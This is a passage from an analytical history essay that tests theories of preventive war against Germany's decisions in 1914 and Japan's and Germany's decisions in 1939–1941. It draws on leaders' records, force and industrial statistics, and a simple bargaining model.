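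A better test would start with estimates that officials wrote before their government decided on war and needed to justify it, then compare each estimate with independent evidence about the same thing. For example, it would check a forecast of how quickly a rival could mobilise against the rival's railways and mobilisation plans rather than its total economic output. Podvig's check of American assessments against Soviet records is a model for this.

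Suppose a general staff predicts that a rival's army will grow from 1 million men to 2 million in three years. If the rival's budget and recruitment plans provided for 1.9 million, the staff was nearly right. If they provided for 1.3 million, the staff was right to expect growth but predicted more than three times the planned increase.

Across many cases, errors that mostly exaggerated the rival's growth would support Van Evera, while small errors in both directions would support Copeland, at least on whether leaders tracked the real trend. But the sample needs to include states that didn't go to war. Even if general staffs overestimate and underestimate their rivals equally often, the ones that overestimate are more likely to recommend an attack, so forecasts from states that started wars would be too gloomy on average.

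## Germany and the rise of Russia, 1905–1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austria-Hungary decided to punish Serbia by force. Serbia looked to Russia for protection, Russia was allied to France, and Austria-Hungary was allied to Germany. On 5 and 6 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to back Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation two days later. By 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

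Those who call this a preventive war argue that German leaders gave the promise, or at least accepted its risks, because they expected Russia to be too strong for them within a few years.

### What German leaders said before the war and after it

German leaders talked this way well before the assassination. In December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Wilhelm called in his military chiefs. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, told them that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better", according to the diary of an admiral who was present. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy, wanted to wait eighteen months, until the Kiel Canal was wide enough for his largest ships. Moltke objected that the army's position would only get worse. The admiral thought the meeting achieved almost nothing, and historians still argue over whether it set a date for war.

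German leaders voiced the same fear in July 1914. On 3 July the military attaché of Saxony, one of the German states, reported from Berlin that the General Staff would be pleased if war came now, since prospects would never be better. Two days later Wilhelm told the Austrian ambassador that Russia was in no way ready to fight. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that in a few years Russia would crush Germany by sheer numbers and would have finished its railways to the frontier. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came.

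The most quotable statements were made after the war had begun. Jagow recorded after the war that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about an early war, before Russia finished rearming. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, Moltke's Austrian counterpart, recalled in his memoirs that Moltke had told him in May 1914 that any delay would worsen their chances. Bethmann told a liberal politician in early 1918, months after losing office, that the war had in a sense been preventive.

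Bethmann famously said that the future belonged to Russia, which weighed on Germany like a growing nightmare, but the remark is hard to date. His assistant, Kurt Riezler, dated it 7 July 1914 in his diary. But the entries for that month are on loose sheets, unlike the rest of the diary, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote them later.

After 1919 German officials had political reasons to choose their words carefully. The Treaty of Versailles held Germany and its allies responsible for the damage from a war that their aggression had imposed on others, and German governments campaigned against that clause. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, the German Foreign Office published over forty volumes of documents, whose editors left out some of Wilhelm's more revealing marginal notes and falsified other papers. An official who admitted to a preventive war was damaging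 Germany's case, which makes the admission more believable, though he may also have preferred to be remembered for going to war out of fear rather than for conquest.

The letter and reports from July 1914 are more reliable evidence. They show that leaders feared Russia when they made their decisions, but not that this fear was their main reason.

### How strong Russia was becoming

Jagow was right that Russia planned a much larger army. Its "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, was to add about 480,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917, an increase of more than a third. French loans were to pay for railways towards the German frontier. These would cut the time Russia needed to deploy its main forces from about 30 days to 18.

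The trend up to that point looks different. The historian Paul Kennedy collected the following figures in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987):

| Measure | Russia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and sailors, 1900 | 1,162,000 | 524,000 |
| Soldiers and sailors, 1910 | 1,285,000 | 694,000 |
| Soldiers and sailors, 1914 | 1,352,000 | 891,000 |
| Steel output, 1900 (million tons) | 2.2 | 6.3 |
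| Steel output, 1913 (million tons) | 4.8 | 17.6 |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1913 | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| Population, 1913 | 175 million | 67 million |

By 1914 the German army had been gaining on Russia's in size for more than a decade. Russia had 2.2 soldiers for each German soldier in 1900 and 1.5 in 1914. If Russia had carried out its programme of army expansion and Germany had added no soldiers, the ratio in 1917 would have been about 2.1, slightly below its 1900 level. Russia's economy was growing at a little over 3 per cent a year, not much faster than Germany's, and its output per person was far lower. Russia's great advantage was its population, which would take decades to turn into industrial strength.

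The decline that frightened Moltke lay almost entirely in the future, though Russia's plans were real and France was providing money. The figures support a fear of Russian army growth over the next three years much better than they support a belief that Russia would dominate in the long run.

In 1914, France and Russia together had about 1.7 times the forces of Germany and Austria-Hungary. The Russian programme alone would have raised this to about 2.1. That shift would have been disastrous for Germany if an attacker could win with twice the defender's numbers, but Germany would still have been safe in 1917 if an attacker needed three times as many. These are peacetime totals, and reserves, training and navies complicate the comparison, but the trend shows why German officers who believed in the power of the attack were so alarmed.

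Russia's railways worried German leaders because a few hundred miles of track could undo Germany's war plan even if the Russian army grew no larger. Moltke planned to send most of the German army west, defeat France in about six weeks, and then turn east. The plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. If Russia's main forces were in place after 18 days, they could be deep in eastern Germany before the German army returned from France.

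German planners gave less weight to Russia's weaknesses. Defeat by Japan in 1905 had set off a revolution, and in July 1914 a wave of strikes hit St Petersburg. Pyotr Durnovo, a former Russian interior minister, had warned the tsar in February 1914 that a war with Germany could end in another revolution. The German staff's own appraisals described Russian commanders as slow to exploit an opening.

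The first weeks of war tested part of the German forecast. Two Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August, sooner than German planners had expected, but this speed helped Russia less than the planners had assumed it would. By the end of the month the Germans had destroyed one of the armies at Tannenberg, and by 1915 Russia was severely short of shells. These events don't fully settle how good the Russian army of 1917 would have been, because the war broke out before Russia could build it.

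### A fear that other governments shared

By 1914, governments in both alliances had come to rate Russia's power very highly, and with hindsight too highly (William Wohlforth, *The Perception of Power*, 1987). The British ambassador in St Petersburg, for instance, advised that year that Russia was becoming so powerful that Britain had to keep its friendship at almost any cost.

British officials had no preventive war to justify, so if they made much the same forecast as Moltke, he probably didn't invent his to get the war he wanted. Such agreement also supports the view that German leaders reasoned sensibly from what they knew. But it is weak evidence that the forecast was right, because governments that read the same newspapers and counted the same railways could all make the same mistake.

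*World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe* (Rowe 1999) offers another reason why fear of decline could spread. World trade almost doubled between 1870 and 1900 and grew by nearly half again before the war. The Stolper–Samuelson theorem, a standard result in trade theory, holds that more trade raises the earnings of whatever a country has in abundance. All five European great powers had abundant labour, and armies at the time needed men more than machines. As civilian wages rose, governments had more trouble getting soldiers. Britain, which relied on volunteers, needed 34,000 recruits a year from 1910 to 1913 but attracted an average of 28,577.

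Each government found its army harder to fill and, in Rowe's account, concluded that it was falling behind its rivals. They couldn't all have been right, because a difficulty shared by every army need not put any country in relative decline. Rowe calls his evidence preliminary, and the German case only partly fits his theory. Germany increased its forces by 28 per cent between 1910 and 1914, more than Russia did. The theory may help to explain why German leaders found further increases politically painful, but it doesn't explain why they feared Russia in particular.

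### Why Germany held back in 1905

If German leaders wanted to fight while Russia was weak, they passed up their best chance in 1905. That year Japan beat the Russian army in Manchuria and sank most of the Russian fleet, and Russia was in revolution. France therefore had no useful ally on land when Germany challenged French plans to control Morocco. Yet Germany agreed to settle the dispute at an international conference in Algeciras, Spain, in 1906, where Austria-Hungary was almost its only supporter.

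The logic of preventive war explains part of this, because in 1905 few people in Berlin expected Russia to recover soon. In the two-period example, with the cost of war at 0.05 per period, a state with a 0.85 chance of winning now and 0.8 later gets 1.60 from war and up to 1.75 from peace. A state with a 0.7 chance now and 0.3 later gets only 1.30 from war, but at most 1.25 from peace. The second state has a stronger reason to fight even though its odds are worse. Germany in 1905 was more like the first state, but in 1914 its leaders believed it was like the second.

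German leaders had other reasons for caution. The army was still re-equipping its artillery. Wilhelm wrote to his chancellor at the end of 1905 that he would have to deal with the socialists at home before he could risk a war abroad. He also hoped to win Russia over. In July 1905 he had persuaded Tsar Nicholas II to sign a treaty of alliance, but Russian ministers kept it from taking effect.

Germany's decision not to fight in 1905 counts against the view that its leaders were simply waiting for a good moment to conquer Europe. It also shows poor forecasting. Russia was rearming in earnest within about five years, so they had badly underestimated it. If they then overestimated it in 1914, they seem to have assumed that the latest trend would continue, rather than to have habitually exaggerated Russian power.

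### What had changed by 1914

Mulligan, in *First World War*, notes that the 44 years of peace between the great powers before 1914 were the longest such period in Europe until the end of the Cold War. An explanation of the war therefore has to account for why earlier crises did not lead to one. Levy and Mulligan's *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021) compares the July crisis with those earlier ones.

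| Crisis | What the quarrel was about | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–6 | French control of Morocco | Germany accepted a conference and lost the argument |
| 1908–9 | Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia | Russia, with its army unready, gave way to German pressure |
| 1911 | Morocco again | Germany settled for territory in central Africa |
| 1912–13 | The Balkan wars, in which Serbia nearly doubled in size | Serbia gave up its gains on the Adriatic, and Germany urged Austria-Hungary not to attack |
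| 1914 | Austria-Hungary's demands on Serbia | No power gave way in time |

Germany's fear of decline can't by itself explain the difference between the last two rows. Moltke was already calling for war in December 1912, but two months later he and Bethmann were urging Vienna to hold back.

By 1914 Austria-Hungary's leaders had watched Serbia grow through two wars and no longer believed that conferences would protect them. Franz Ferdinand, who had repeatedly argued against attacking Serbia, was dead. Austria-Hungary had shown little interest in fighting for German claims during the Moroccan crises, but the 1914 crisis concerned its own dispute with Serbia, so Germany could count on it.

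Russia's recovery then made German leaders more willing to fight soon and Russian leaders less willing to give way again. A comparison of five crises can't show how much each change mattered, since several happened together, but it does suggest that the preventive motive could lead to war only in a quarrel where Austria-Hungary would fight and Russia would not back down.

### Why Russia did not wait

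A rising state should avoid war until it is stronger. Levy and Mulligan examined this incentive in *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017), which covers Russia's behaviour as well as Germany's. Russia had avoided war before. It backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and in the winter of 1913–14 its ministers decided not to use force when a German general took command of Ottoman troops in Constantinople.

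The best account of why Russia's leaders chose differently in July 1914 comes from the memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, who described the decisive cabinet meeting of 24 July. The foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, said that Germany had treated earlier Russian concessions as weakness, and that Russia would lose its standing in the Balkans if it abandoned Serbia. The agriculture minister, Alexander Krivoshein, said that Russia's rearmament was incomplete but that further concessions would not guarantee peace. Bark wrote after the government he had served collapsed, so his account needs the same caution as the German recollections.

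If he reported them accurately, the ministers expected that Russia would lose allies if it waited, and might face the same demand again the next year. Russia also faced a smaller window of vulnerability of its own. The Ottoman Empire was about to receive two modern battleships from British yards, and Russia would have nothing to match them in the Black Sea until its own were ready. France's support, on the other hand, was unusually firm in 1914, and its president had just visited St Petersburg.

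Marc Trachtenberg is more critical of Russia and France in the debate that Jervis and colleagues published. He argues that neither seriously considered a settlement that would punish Serbia but leave it independent, and that the way both concealed their military preparations shows they knew the risk. His argument bears on who was responsible for the war, but it doesn't make Russia's motive preventive. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, classes the Russian mobilisation as preemptive because Russia was trying to mobilise before other states did.

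### What a stronger Russia would have done

German leaders had more reason to fear Russian pressure than Russian invasion. In February 1914 Russian ministers and officers discussed how Russia might one day seize the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. They concluded that Russia lacked the means and that an attempt would probably start a general war. No comparable plan to take German territory has been found, which fits Stephen Schuker's objection that German leaders had no intelligence of hostile Russian intentions.

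A Russia with two million men under arms could still have demanded more in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's only dependable ally, might not have survived many such demands. Fearon's commitment problem covers this case, because it requires only that the declining state fear a worse bargain later. But under such a bargain Germany would have lost influence in south-eastern Europe, a much smaller loss than the national destruction Jagow described.

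Russia might also have lost friends as it grew. Britain and Russia had settled their colonial disputes in 1907 but were quarrelling again over Persia by 1914. Some British officials wanted to stay on good terms with Russia because it was strong, as the ambassador's advice shows, while others were losing patience with it. German forecasters mostly assumed that the coalition would hold together as its strongest member grew stronger, which is a risky assumption about any alliance.

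### How far Germany had isolated itself

German policy did much to build the coalition of France, Russia and Britain. In 1890 Germany let a treaty with Russia lapse, and within four years Russia had allied itself to France. From 1898 Tirpitz built a battle fleet in the North Sea that British leaders could only see as aimed at them. Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904, and when Germany tested the new friendship over Morocco, the two governments began military talks. In 1909 Germany won the crisis over Bosnia by threatening Russia, which gave Russia a strong reason to rearm. The German army law of 1913 helped the French government win a vote for three years' military service and helped the Russian government justify its Great Programme.

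German leaders expected their fleet to discourage Britain from siding against them. Van Evera collects examples of their belief that other states would side with the strong. In February 1914 Jagow forecast that Britain would hesitate to fight for France and wrote, "We have not built our fleet in vain". Bethmann hoped that growing German strength would persuade Britain to give up its traditional balancing and come to terms with Germany. Leaders who reason like this are unlikely to notice when their own arms buildup is driving other states into the alliance they fear.

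Germany created only part of its window of vulnerability, and that part was much more diplomatic than demographic. Russia would have had 175 million people and a growing economy whatever Germany did. Even in diplomacy, the Franco-Russian alliance predated Germany's naval buildup, and Britain had its own colonial reasons to come to terms with France and Russia.

Germany had two remedies short of war. It could slow the naval race, but talks with Britain in 1912 broke down partly because Germany wanted a promise of neutrality in return, which Britain would not give. It could also enlarge the army. Germany trained little more than half of its eligible young men, while France trained over four-fifths, and it spent a smaller share of its national income on defence than France or Russia. In 1912–13 the General Staff asked for three more army corps, but the war ministry refused, partly because it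 feared having to take officers from the wrong social classes.

Copeland argues that arms racing was hopeless against a rival with Russia's potential power. That may be right over thirty years, but Germany had more than three times Russia's steel output and a large pool of untrained men, which gave it ample capacity to respond in the three years to 1917.

Moltke had also narrowed his own choices. In 1913 his staff stopped updating its alternative plan for sending the main army east. After that Germany could only fight Russia by attacking France first, through Belgium, which made British entry much more likely. Germany's strategy also then depended on how quickly Russia could move its army by rail.

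### Whether German leaders wanted the war

Copeland argues that Bethmann and Moltke acted deliberately in July 1914. In his account, they had held back in earlier crises to wait for the army increase and the Kiel Canal, both of which were ready that summer. They then preferred a continental war to a victory over Serbia alone, and used the last week of diplomacy to make Russia look like the attacker. On 1 August, the admiral who had recorded the 1912 meeting wrote in his diary that the government had succeeded very well in making Germany appear the victim.

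That reading explains why Germany did so little to slow Austria-Hungary down for most of July. But the diary entry is weaker evidence than it seems, because every government wanted to look innocent, as 1914-1918-online shows. The French president kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accident could make France look like the aggressor, and nobody takes that as proof that he wanted war. German leaders needed the support of socialists and trade unions whether or not they had sought the war.

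The events of the night of 29–30 July are also hard to reconcile with Copeland's reading. After Britain warned that it would not stay neutral, Bethmann urged Vienna to occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. Copeland treats this as part of the performance. But Moltke was meanwhile pressing Vienna to mobilise against Russia, and the Austrian foreign minister asked who was in charge in Berlin. In his letter of 18 July, Jagow also argued at length for keeping the war local, and predicted that Russia would back down if Austria-Hungary acted firmly. It is easier to believe that Bethmann was gambling. If Russia gave way, its alliance with France would suffer, and if it fought, Germany would be better off fighting then than in 1917. On this view, the preventive argument made the gamble look acceptable to Bethmann, but war was not the result he preferred.

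Several historians give the fear of Russia an even smaller role. The French historian Pierre Renouvin held German and Austro-Hungarian leaders mainly responsible, stressing their willingness to risk war and the German belief that it was coming anyway. The Italian journalist Luigi Albertini, who wrote the most detailed of the early studies, saw a chain of reckless errors and placed final responsibility on German military planners, whose mobilisation plan led directly to war. The German historian Gerhard Ritter denied that either the politicians or the generals had wanted war, and blamed civilians who deferred to military necessity. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s revived the argument over German guilt, explained German policy by the closing window together with a wish for expansion and trouble at home.

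Albertini and Ritter explain the disorder of the last days better than Copeland does, but they are weaker on why the General Staff was so pleased on 3 July, before any mobilisation timetable had begun. Fischer argued that pressure at home drove an expansionist policy. Trachtenberg went back to the documents Fischer used and found that they did not support this claim, although Schuker thinks most of Fischer's readings survive. Domestic trouble had also been worse in some earlier years, as Wilhelm's letter of 1905 suggests, and had not led to war.

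### Whether fighting was a sound answer

The Russian build-up was real, but Van Evera's strongest argument that the German window was unreal is that defenders had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made attacking much harder, for Germany in France as well as for Russia in the east. This helps to explain both why Germany's war plan failed and why its fear of Russia was excessive.

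Moltke's own papers suggest that he partly understood how destructive a general war would be. In 1905 he told Wilhelm that the next war would be a long and exhausting struggle between whole peoples. At the end of July 1914 he warned Bethmann that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades. These beliefs should have weighed heavily against fighting. But he also thought that war was bound to come, so he considered only when to fight and ignored the peaceful alternatives.

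The eastern front is the nearest thing to a test of the defensive alternative. From 1914 to 1917 Germany and Austria-Hungary fought Russia while most of the German army was in the west, and in March 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government accepted a crushing peace. If war had come in 1917, Germany could probably have used its railways and fortifications to hold off a stronger Russia, particularly if it had left Belgium alone and given Britain less reason to join in. Instead it chose to begin the war in 1914 and lost about two million soldiers.

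## Germany in 1939–1941 and Japan in 1941: declines the states had helped to cause

Germany's leaders before 1914 had helped to unite their enemies, but Russia would have grown stronger whatever they did. Between the world wars, Germany and Japan did much more to cause their own declines. Each expanded or armed ahead of its rivals, alarmed them into arming too, and then went to war partly because they were catching up.

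A state can create its own window of vulnerability by arming early or expanding. Its rivals respond with weapons, alliances or embargoes, and its planners forecast, often correctly, that the state's position will get worse. The planners then press for an attack before the rivals' response is complete.

The planners can get every figure right and still overlook the best remedy, because they treat the rival's response as fixed. Van Evera describes this error in his teaching notes, and it goes with a habit of attributing one's own aggression to circumstances and a rival's to character. In the two-period example, a state with a 0.8 chance of winning now and 0.4 later gets 1.50 from war and at most 1.35 from peace, so it fights. But suppose its later chance is only 0.4 because its own policy alarms the rival, and would be 0.7 if it dropped that policy. Peace would then be worth up to 1.65, so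 the state could give up 0.15 of the prize to reassure its rival and still do as well as by fighting.

### Japan's path to the oil embargo

Japan invaded China in July 1937 and could not finish the war. Its leaders wanted an economic bloc in Asia that would end their dependence on foreign suppliers, but fighting for it used up materials they had to buy abroad. About four-fifths of Japan's oil came from the United States, which for several years objected to the war in China without doing much to stop it.

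| What happened | What the United States did next |
|---|---|
| Japan invaded China, July 1937 | Voted to enlarge its navy by a fifth (1938) and gave notice that it would end its trade treaty with Japan (1939) |
| Germany defeated France, June 1940 | Voted to enlarge its navy by about 70 per cent more |
| Japan occupied northern Indochina, September 1940 | Banned exports of scrap iron and steel to Japan |
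| Japan moved into southern Indochina, July 1941 | Froze Japanese funds, which stopped the oil |

Indochina was a French colony, and bases in its south put Japanese forces within reach of the Dutch East Indies, the nearest large source of oil. Talks with the Dutch had failed in June, and Japan's leaders hoped that a threat would make the Dutch agree to a deal. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army after the war, describes the American embargo as a complete surprise to Japan's government and high command.

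The surprise is partly understandable. The historian Jonathan Utley argues that President Franklin Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but that American officials turned the freeze into a full embargo by never releasing the money to pay for the oil. Still, Japan's leaders had knowingly taken a large risk. According to *Decision Reached Following the Imperial Conference of July 2, 1941*, they had resolved to build their sphere in East Asia "regardless of any change in the world situation" and accepted that this might mean war with Britain and the United States.

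After the embargo, Japanese planners forecast two kinds of decline, the first in oil. Japan had 8.4 million tons stored at home, and the planners expected to use about 6.7 million in the first year of a war, so without new supplies the stock would last fifteen months. Van Evera estimates that it would have lasted at most two years if Japan stayed at peace. The navy alone was burning 400 tons an hour, or 3.5 million tons a year.

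The second was in ships. Japan's naval planners expected to have 7 tons of warships for every 10 American tons in late 1941, 5 in 1943 and 3 in 1944. They thought Japan had a chance of winning at a ratio of 5 to 10 or better, because the United States had to keep ships in the Atlantic and would have to attack across an ocean. In 1941 Japan had 320,000 tons of warships under construction, and the United States had 900,000.

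The naval forecast was sound, because Congress had already approved the ships. The industrial gap was even larger. Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* puts the United States' share of the powers' combined war potential in 1937 at 41.7 per cent and Japan's at 3.5 per cent, a ratio of twelve to one. In 1941 the United States built about 26,000 aircraft and Japan about 5,000.

Japan did far more to cause its oil shortage than its decline in naval strength relative to the United States. The embargo followed directly from Japan's advance, while the largest increase in the American navy followed Germany's victory over France. By the planners' figures, the naval balance would have allowed Japan to wait until 1943, but the oil shortage made the decision urgent in 1941. According to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the head of the government's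 Planning Board warned in October that if Japan put off war from December to March, it would run out of fuel halfway through the second year of fighting.

### What Japan's leaders discussed that autumn

Japanese ministers and military chiefs settled policy at liaison conferences, then presented it to the emperor at imperial conferences. At the imperial conference of 6 September, they gave diplomacy until early October to succeed. *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* attributes the crisis to the "hostile attitude" of America, Britain and the Netherlands. Its minimum demands included that America and Britain neither obstruct Japan's settlement of the war in China nor acquire new military rights there, in Thailand or in the Dutch East Indies.

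A paper for the same meeting advised that if the Americans refused these terms, Japan should conclude that their real aim was "to bring Japan to her knees". But a refusal would have been weak evidence of that aim, because an American government that only wanted Japan out of China would have refused too.

Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, then argued in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* that the decision could not wait, because Japan's oil stocks were shrinking daily and by the second half of 1942 American preparations would be so advanced that Japan would find them hard to oppose. But he also expected the Americans to fight a long war. Even defeating their main fleet would not end it, he believed, because Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. He proposed to seize bases and oilfields quickly and hold them. After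 that, he thought, national strength and world events would mostly decide the outcome.

General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, became prime minister in October. In November he told his colleagues that if Japan did nothing, in two years the armed forces would have no oil and the ships would stop moving, and that Japan might become "a third-class nation after two or three years if we just sat tight". He had also warned in September that the United States might use an agreement to gain time and attack once it was stronger.

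The conferences were very rushed. On 23 October General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, objected to spending four or five days on further study. A week later two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if the meeting had to last all night. Van Evera concludes that the participants never seriously discussed Japan's chances of winning.

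Japan's leaders discussed the opening months of the war in detail. On 5 November 1941 Nagano put the ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese at 10 to 7.5, but four-tenths of the American ships were in the Atlantic, so Japan would start with an advantage of 7.5 to 6 in the Pacific. Sugiyama expected to conquer the Philippines in about 50 days, Malaya in 100 and the Dutch East Indies in 150. According to *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, also saw a very good chance of winning the early battles, but he was much less confident about a third year of war.

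Japan's leaders never worked out how the war would end. A plan of 13 November relied on Germany and Italy to help defeat Britain, after which the United States was supposed to lose the will to fight. Yet *Conclusions Reached After Study*, which records the findings of the October conferences, predicted that the European war would probably drag on. The Soviet army began its counter-attack outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. Van Evera cites Utley's argument that if Japan had waited until the spring of 1942, it might never have attacked, because by then a German victory looked doubtful.

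The plan also aimed to persuade Americans that a war with Japan was pointless, but a surprise attack on their fleet was likely to do the opposite. In the cabinet, only the war and navy ministers officially knew about the attack in advance, so the other members had little chance to ask how Americans would react.

Even the official figures should have worried the leaders at the conferences. Counting captured oil, Japan's planners expected to have 150,000 tons left after two years of war, about eleven days' supply. They also assumed that Japan would lose no more than a million tons of merchant shipping a year, but it lost nearly four million in 1944.

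The Japanese government had access to gloomier advice. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog essay, describes a study by the government's Total War Research Institute that predicted early victories followed by shortages, blockade and defeat within several years. The blog is a weak source for the details, but the leaders did not need the institute's warning, because Nagano had already told the emperor much the same about American industry and a long war.

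### Whether Japan had a better choice

Copeland holds that Japan's leaders were right that their country was declining and went to war because every alternative looked worse. The records support him on the decline and show that several leaders understood how poor their odds were, so he is right that they weren't simply deluded about American power.

But to defend their choice, he needs to show that peace would have been very bad. In the two-period example, if the rival concedes as much as it can, a state with less than an even chance of winning never gains by fighting, however steep its decline, because it could have the whole prize for the first period without a war. So a state with poor odds should fight only if the rival will concede very little. Suppose Japan had a 0.3 chance of winning now and no chance later, and war would do it damage worth 0.1 per period. War would then be worth 0.40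 to Japan. It would be the better choice only if peace left Japan with less than 0.40 in total over the two periods.

The American terms were harsh, but they would have left Japan its home islands, Korea and Taiwan. In a note delivered on 26 November, Secretary of State Cordell Hull called for Japan to leave China and Indochina and to support no Chinese government except that of Chiang Kai-shek, Japan's enemy. In return, the United States offered to restore trade, unfreeze Japanese funds and negotiate a non-aggression pact.

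Tojo told the imperial conference on 1 December that accepting the American demands would endanger Japan's existence. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the emperor's advisory council, said that further concessions would undo Japan's gains from its war with China in 1894. Hara also asked whether the demand to leave China covered Manchuria, which Japan had seized in 1931. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, said he wasn't sure but believed it did. The conference approved war that afternoon without settling the question, although Japan would have lost much more by accepting if Manchuria was included.

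Japan's leaders had also considered changing the policy that had brought on the embargo. Records held by JACAR, Japan's digital archive of Asian history, describe a meeting on 12 October at the home of Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe. Konoe and his foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China to reach an agreement with the United States, but Tojo strongly opposed it. Konoe resigned within days, and Tojo replaced him.

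Misreading the cause of the decline therefore explains only part of Japan's decision. The leaders blamed American hostility, but they knew that withdrawing from China might restore the oil supply. They refused to withdraw because they highly valued their position there. If they made a mistake at this stage, it was risking everything Japan had to keep a position it could have survived without.

A smaller retreat might have gained Japan time. In November Japan offered to move its troops from southern to northern Indochina if the United States supplied oil and stopped hindering a settlement with China. American officials drafted a three-month truce that would have resumed small oil shipments, but Hull dropped it after China protested and reports arrived of Japanese troopships heading south.

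The best argument for Copeland's view is that the United States might have gone on to demand more. Its buildup in the Philippines was due to finish in early 1942, and Japan's oil stocks would have shrunk during negotiations, so Japan faced a real commitment problem. But Japan's leaders disagreed about whether the United States would ever attack. Nagano put the chance at about half, the army's deputy chief of staff thought war was unavoidable, and Togo and the finance minister doubted that the United States would attack.

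American records support the doubters. On 5 November 1941, the day the emperor approved the plan for war, the heads of the American army and navy advised Roosevelt not to send Japan an ultimatum, because Germany was the more dangerous enemy. If Japan waited, it could expect more pressure over China, but an unprovoked American attack was much less likely.

### How Germany gained its lead

Germany's decline relative to Britain and France also followed from its own policy, because it had gained its lead by arming first. In 1930, Germany spent 16% as much on its forces as Britain and France combined. It spent half as much as they did in 1933, the year Hitler took power, 1.2 times as much by 1935, and 2.1 times as much in both 1937 and 1938.

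Germany could not keep its lead in rearmament. Its military spending rose from 3 per cent of national output in 1933 to 17 per cent in 1938, while Britain's rose from 3 to only 8 per cent of national income. But Britain and France had about one and a half times Germany's industrial capacity, so if they devoted the same share of output to their militaries, they would outspend it by about three to two. Kennedy's figures for aircraft production show how quickly the lead was shrinking.

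| Aircraft built | Germany | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 5,200 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 1939 | 8,300 | 7,900 | 3,200 |
| 1940 | 10,200 | 15,000 | Defeated in June |

Hitler foresaw Germany's decline and correctly identified its cause, and he treated it as a reason to attack sooner. In November 1937 he told his commanders and foreign minister that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its weapons would become outdated as other countries rearmed. According to his adjutant's record, he added that the world expected a German attack and was strengthening its defences every year.

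By 1939 Hitler thought he had even less time than in 1937. In August he told his generals that Germany must strike or face "certain annihilation sooner or later". That November, arguing for an attack on France, he said that the balance of forces might no longer be favourable in six months. The historian Adam Tooze adds an economic reason in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Germany was so short of foreign currency and raw materials in 1939 that it had to cut steel supplies to its armed forces just as its rivals were rearming faster.

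The spending and aircraft figures support Hitler's forecast that Germany's lead would shrink, but not his claim that it faced annihilation. Britain and France had let him take part of Czechoslovakia in September 1938 to avoid a war, and they were arming to deter him. Nothing suggests that they would have attacked Germany if it had stayed within its borders. Hitler was about to lose an opportunity to conquer, but he told his generals that Germany's survival was at risk.

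### How Germany miscounted the Soviet army

In late 1940 Hitler argued that Germany would be at a clear high in leadership, equipment and troops by the next spring, and the Soviet Union at an unmistakable low. He was right that the Red Army was growing. The Soviet defence budget rose from about 23 billion roubles in 1938 to 57 billion in 1940, and the army grew from about 1.5 million men to more than 4 million by early 1941.

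Hitler counted on the damage that Stalin's purge of officers in 1937–38 had done to the Red Army. Van Evera repeats an older estimate that the purge killed roughly half the officer corps. Later research in Soviet personnel records gives a lower figure of about 35,000 officers dismissed, nearly a third of whom were back in service by 1940. The purge destroyed much of the high command, but the army had begun to recover.

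The German army's worst mistake was to underestimate how many divisions it would have to defeat in the Soviet Union. Franz Halder, its chief of staff, wrote in his diary on 11 August 1941, seven weeks into the invasion, that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. He noted that many were poorly armed and led, but that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Soviets replaced them with another dozen.

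Part of the difference came from divisions that the Soviet Union raised after the invasion began, so the Germans had underestimated how fast it could mobilise as well as the size of its existing army. Their plan depended on destroying most of the Red Army near the frontier within weeks, and it would fail against an enemy that could replace its losses.

Van Evera worries mainly about leaders who exaggerate how strong a rival will become, but Halder's staff had underestimated how strong their rival already was. If the state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.8 to 0.4 actually has only a 0.6 chance now, war is worth 1.10 to it and peace is worth up to 1.35. It is still declining, but it has already missed its best moment to attack.

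German planners had some excuse for underestimating the Soviet Union. The Red Army had fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and British and American intelligence also expected a quick German victory in 1941. It is harder to justify the planners' choice of a plan that would fail if their estimate was wrong.

### Ideology and the window as causes

Van Evera's comparison of windows with ideology can't show why Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, because both explanations predict the attack. Choosing between them requires evidence about what Germany intended to do there and whether it really feared a Soviet attack.

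German plans from before the invasion point to ideology. Officials expected to seize so much food that millions of Soviet civilians would starve, the army had orders to shoot captured political officers, and Hitler wanted the land for German settlers. A government that only wanted to remove a military threat would not have needed any of this.

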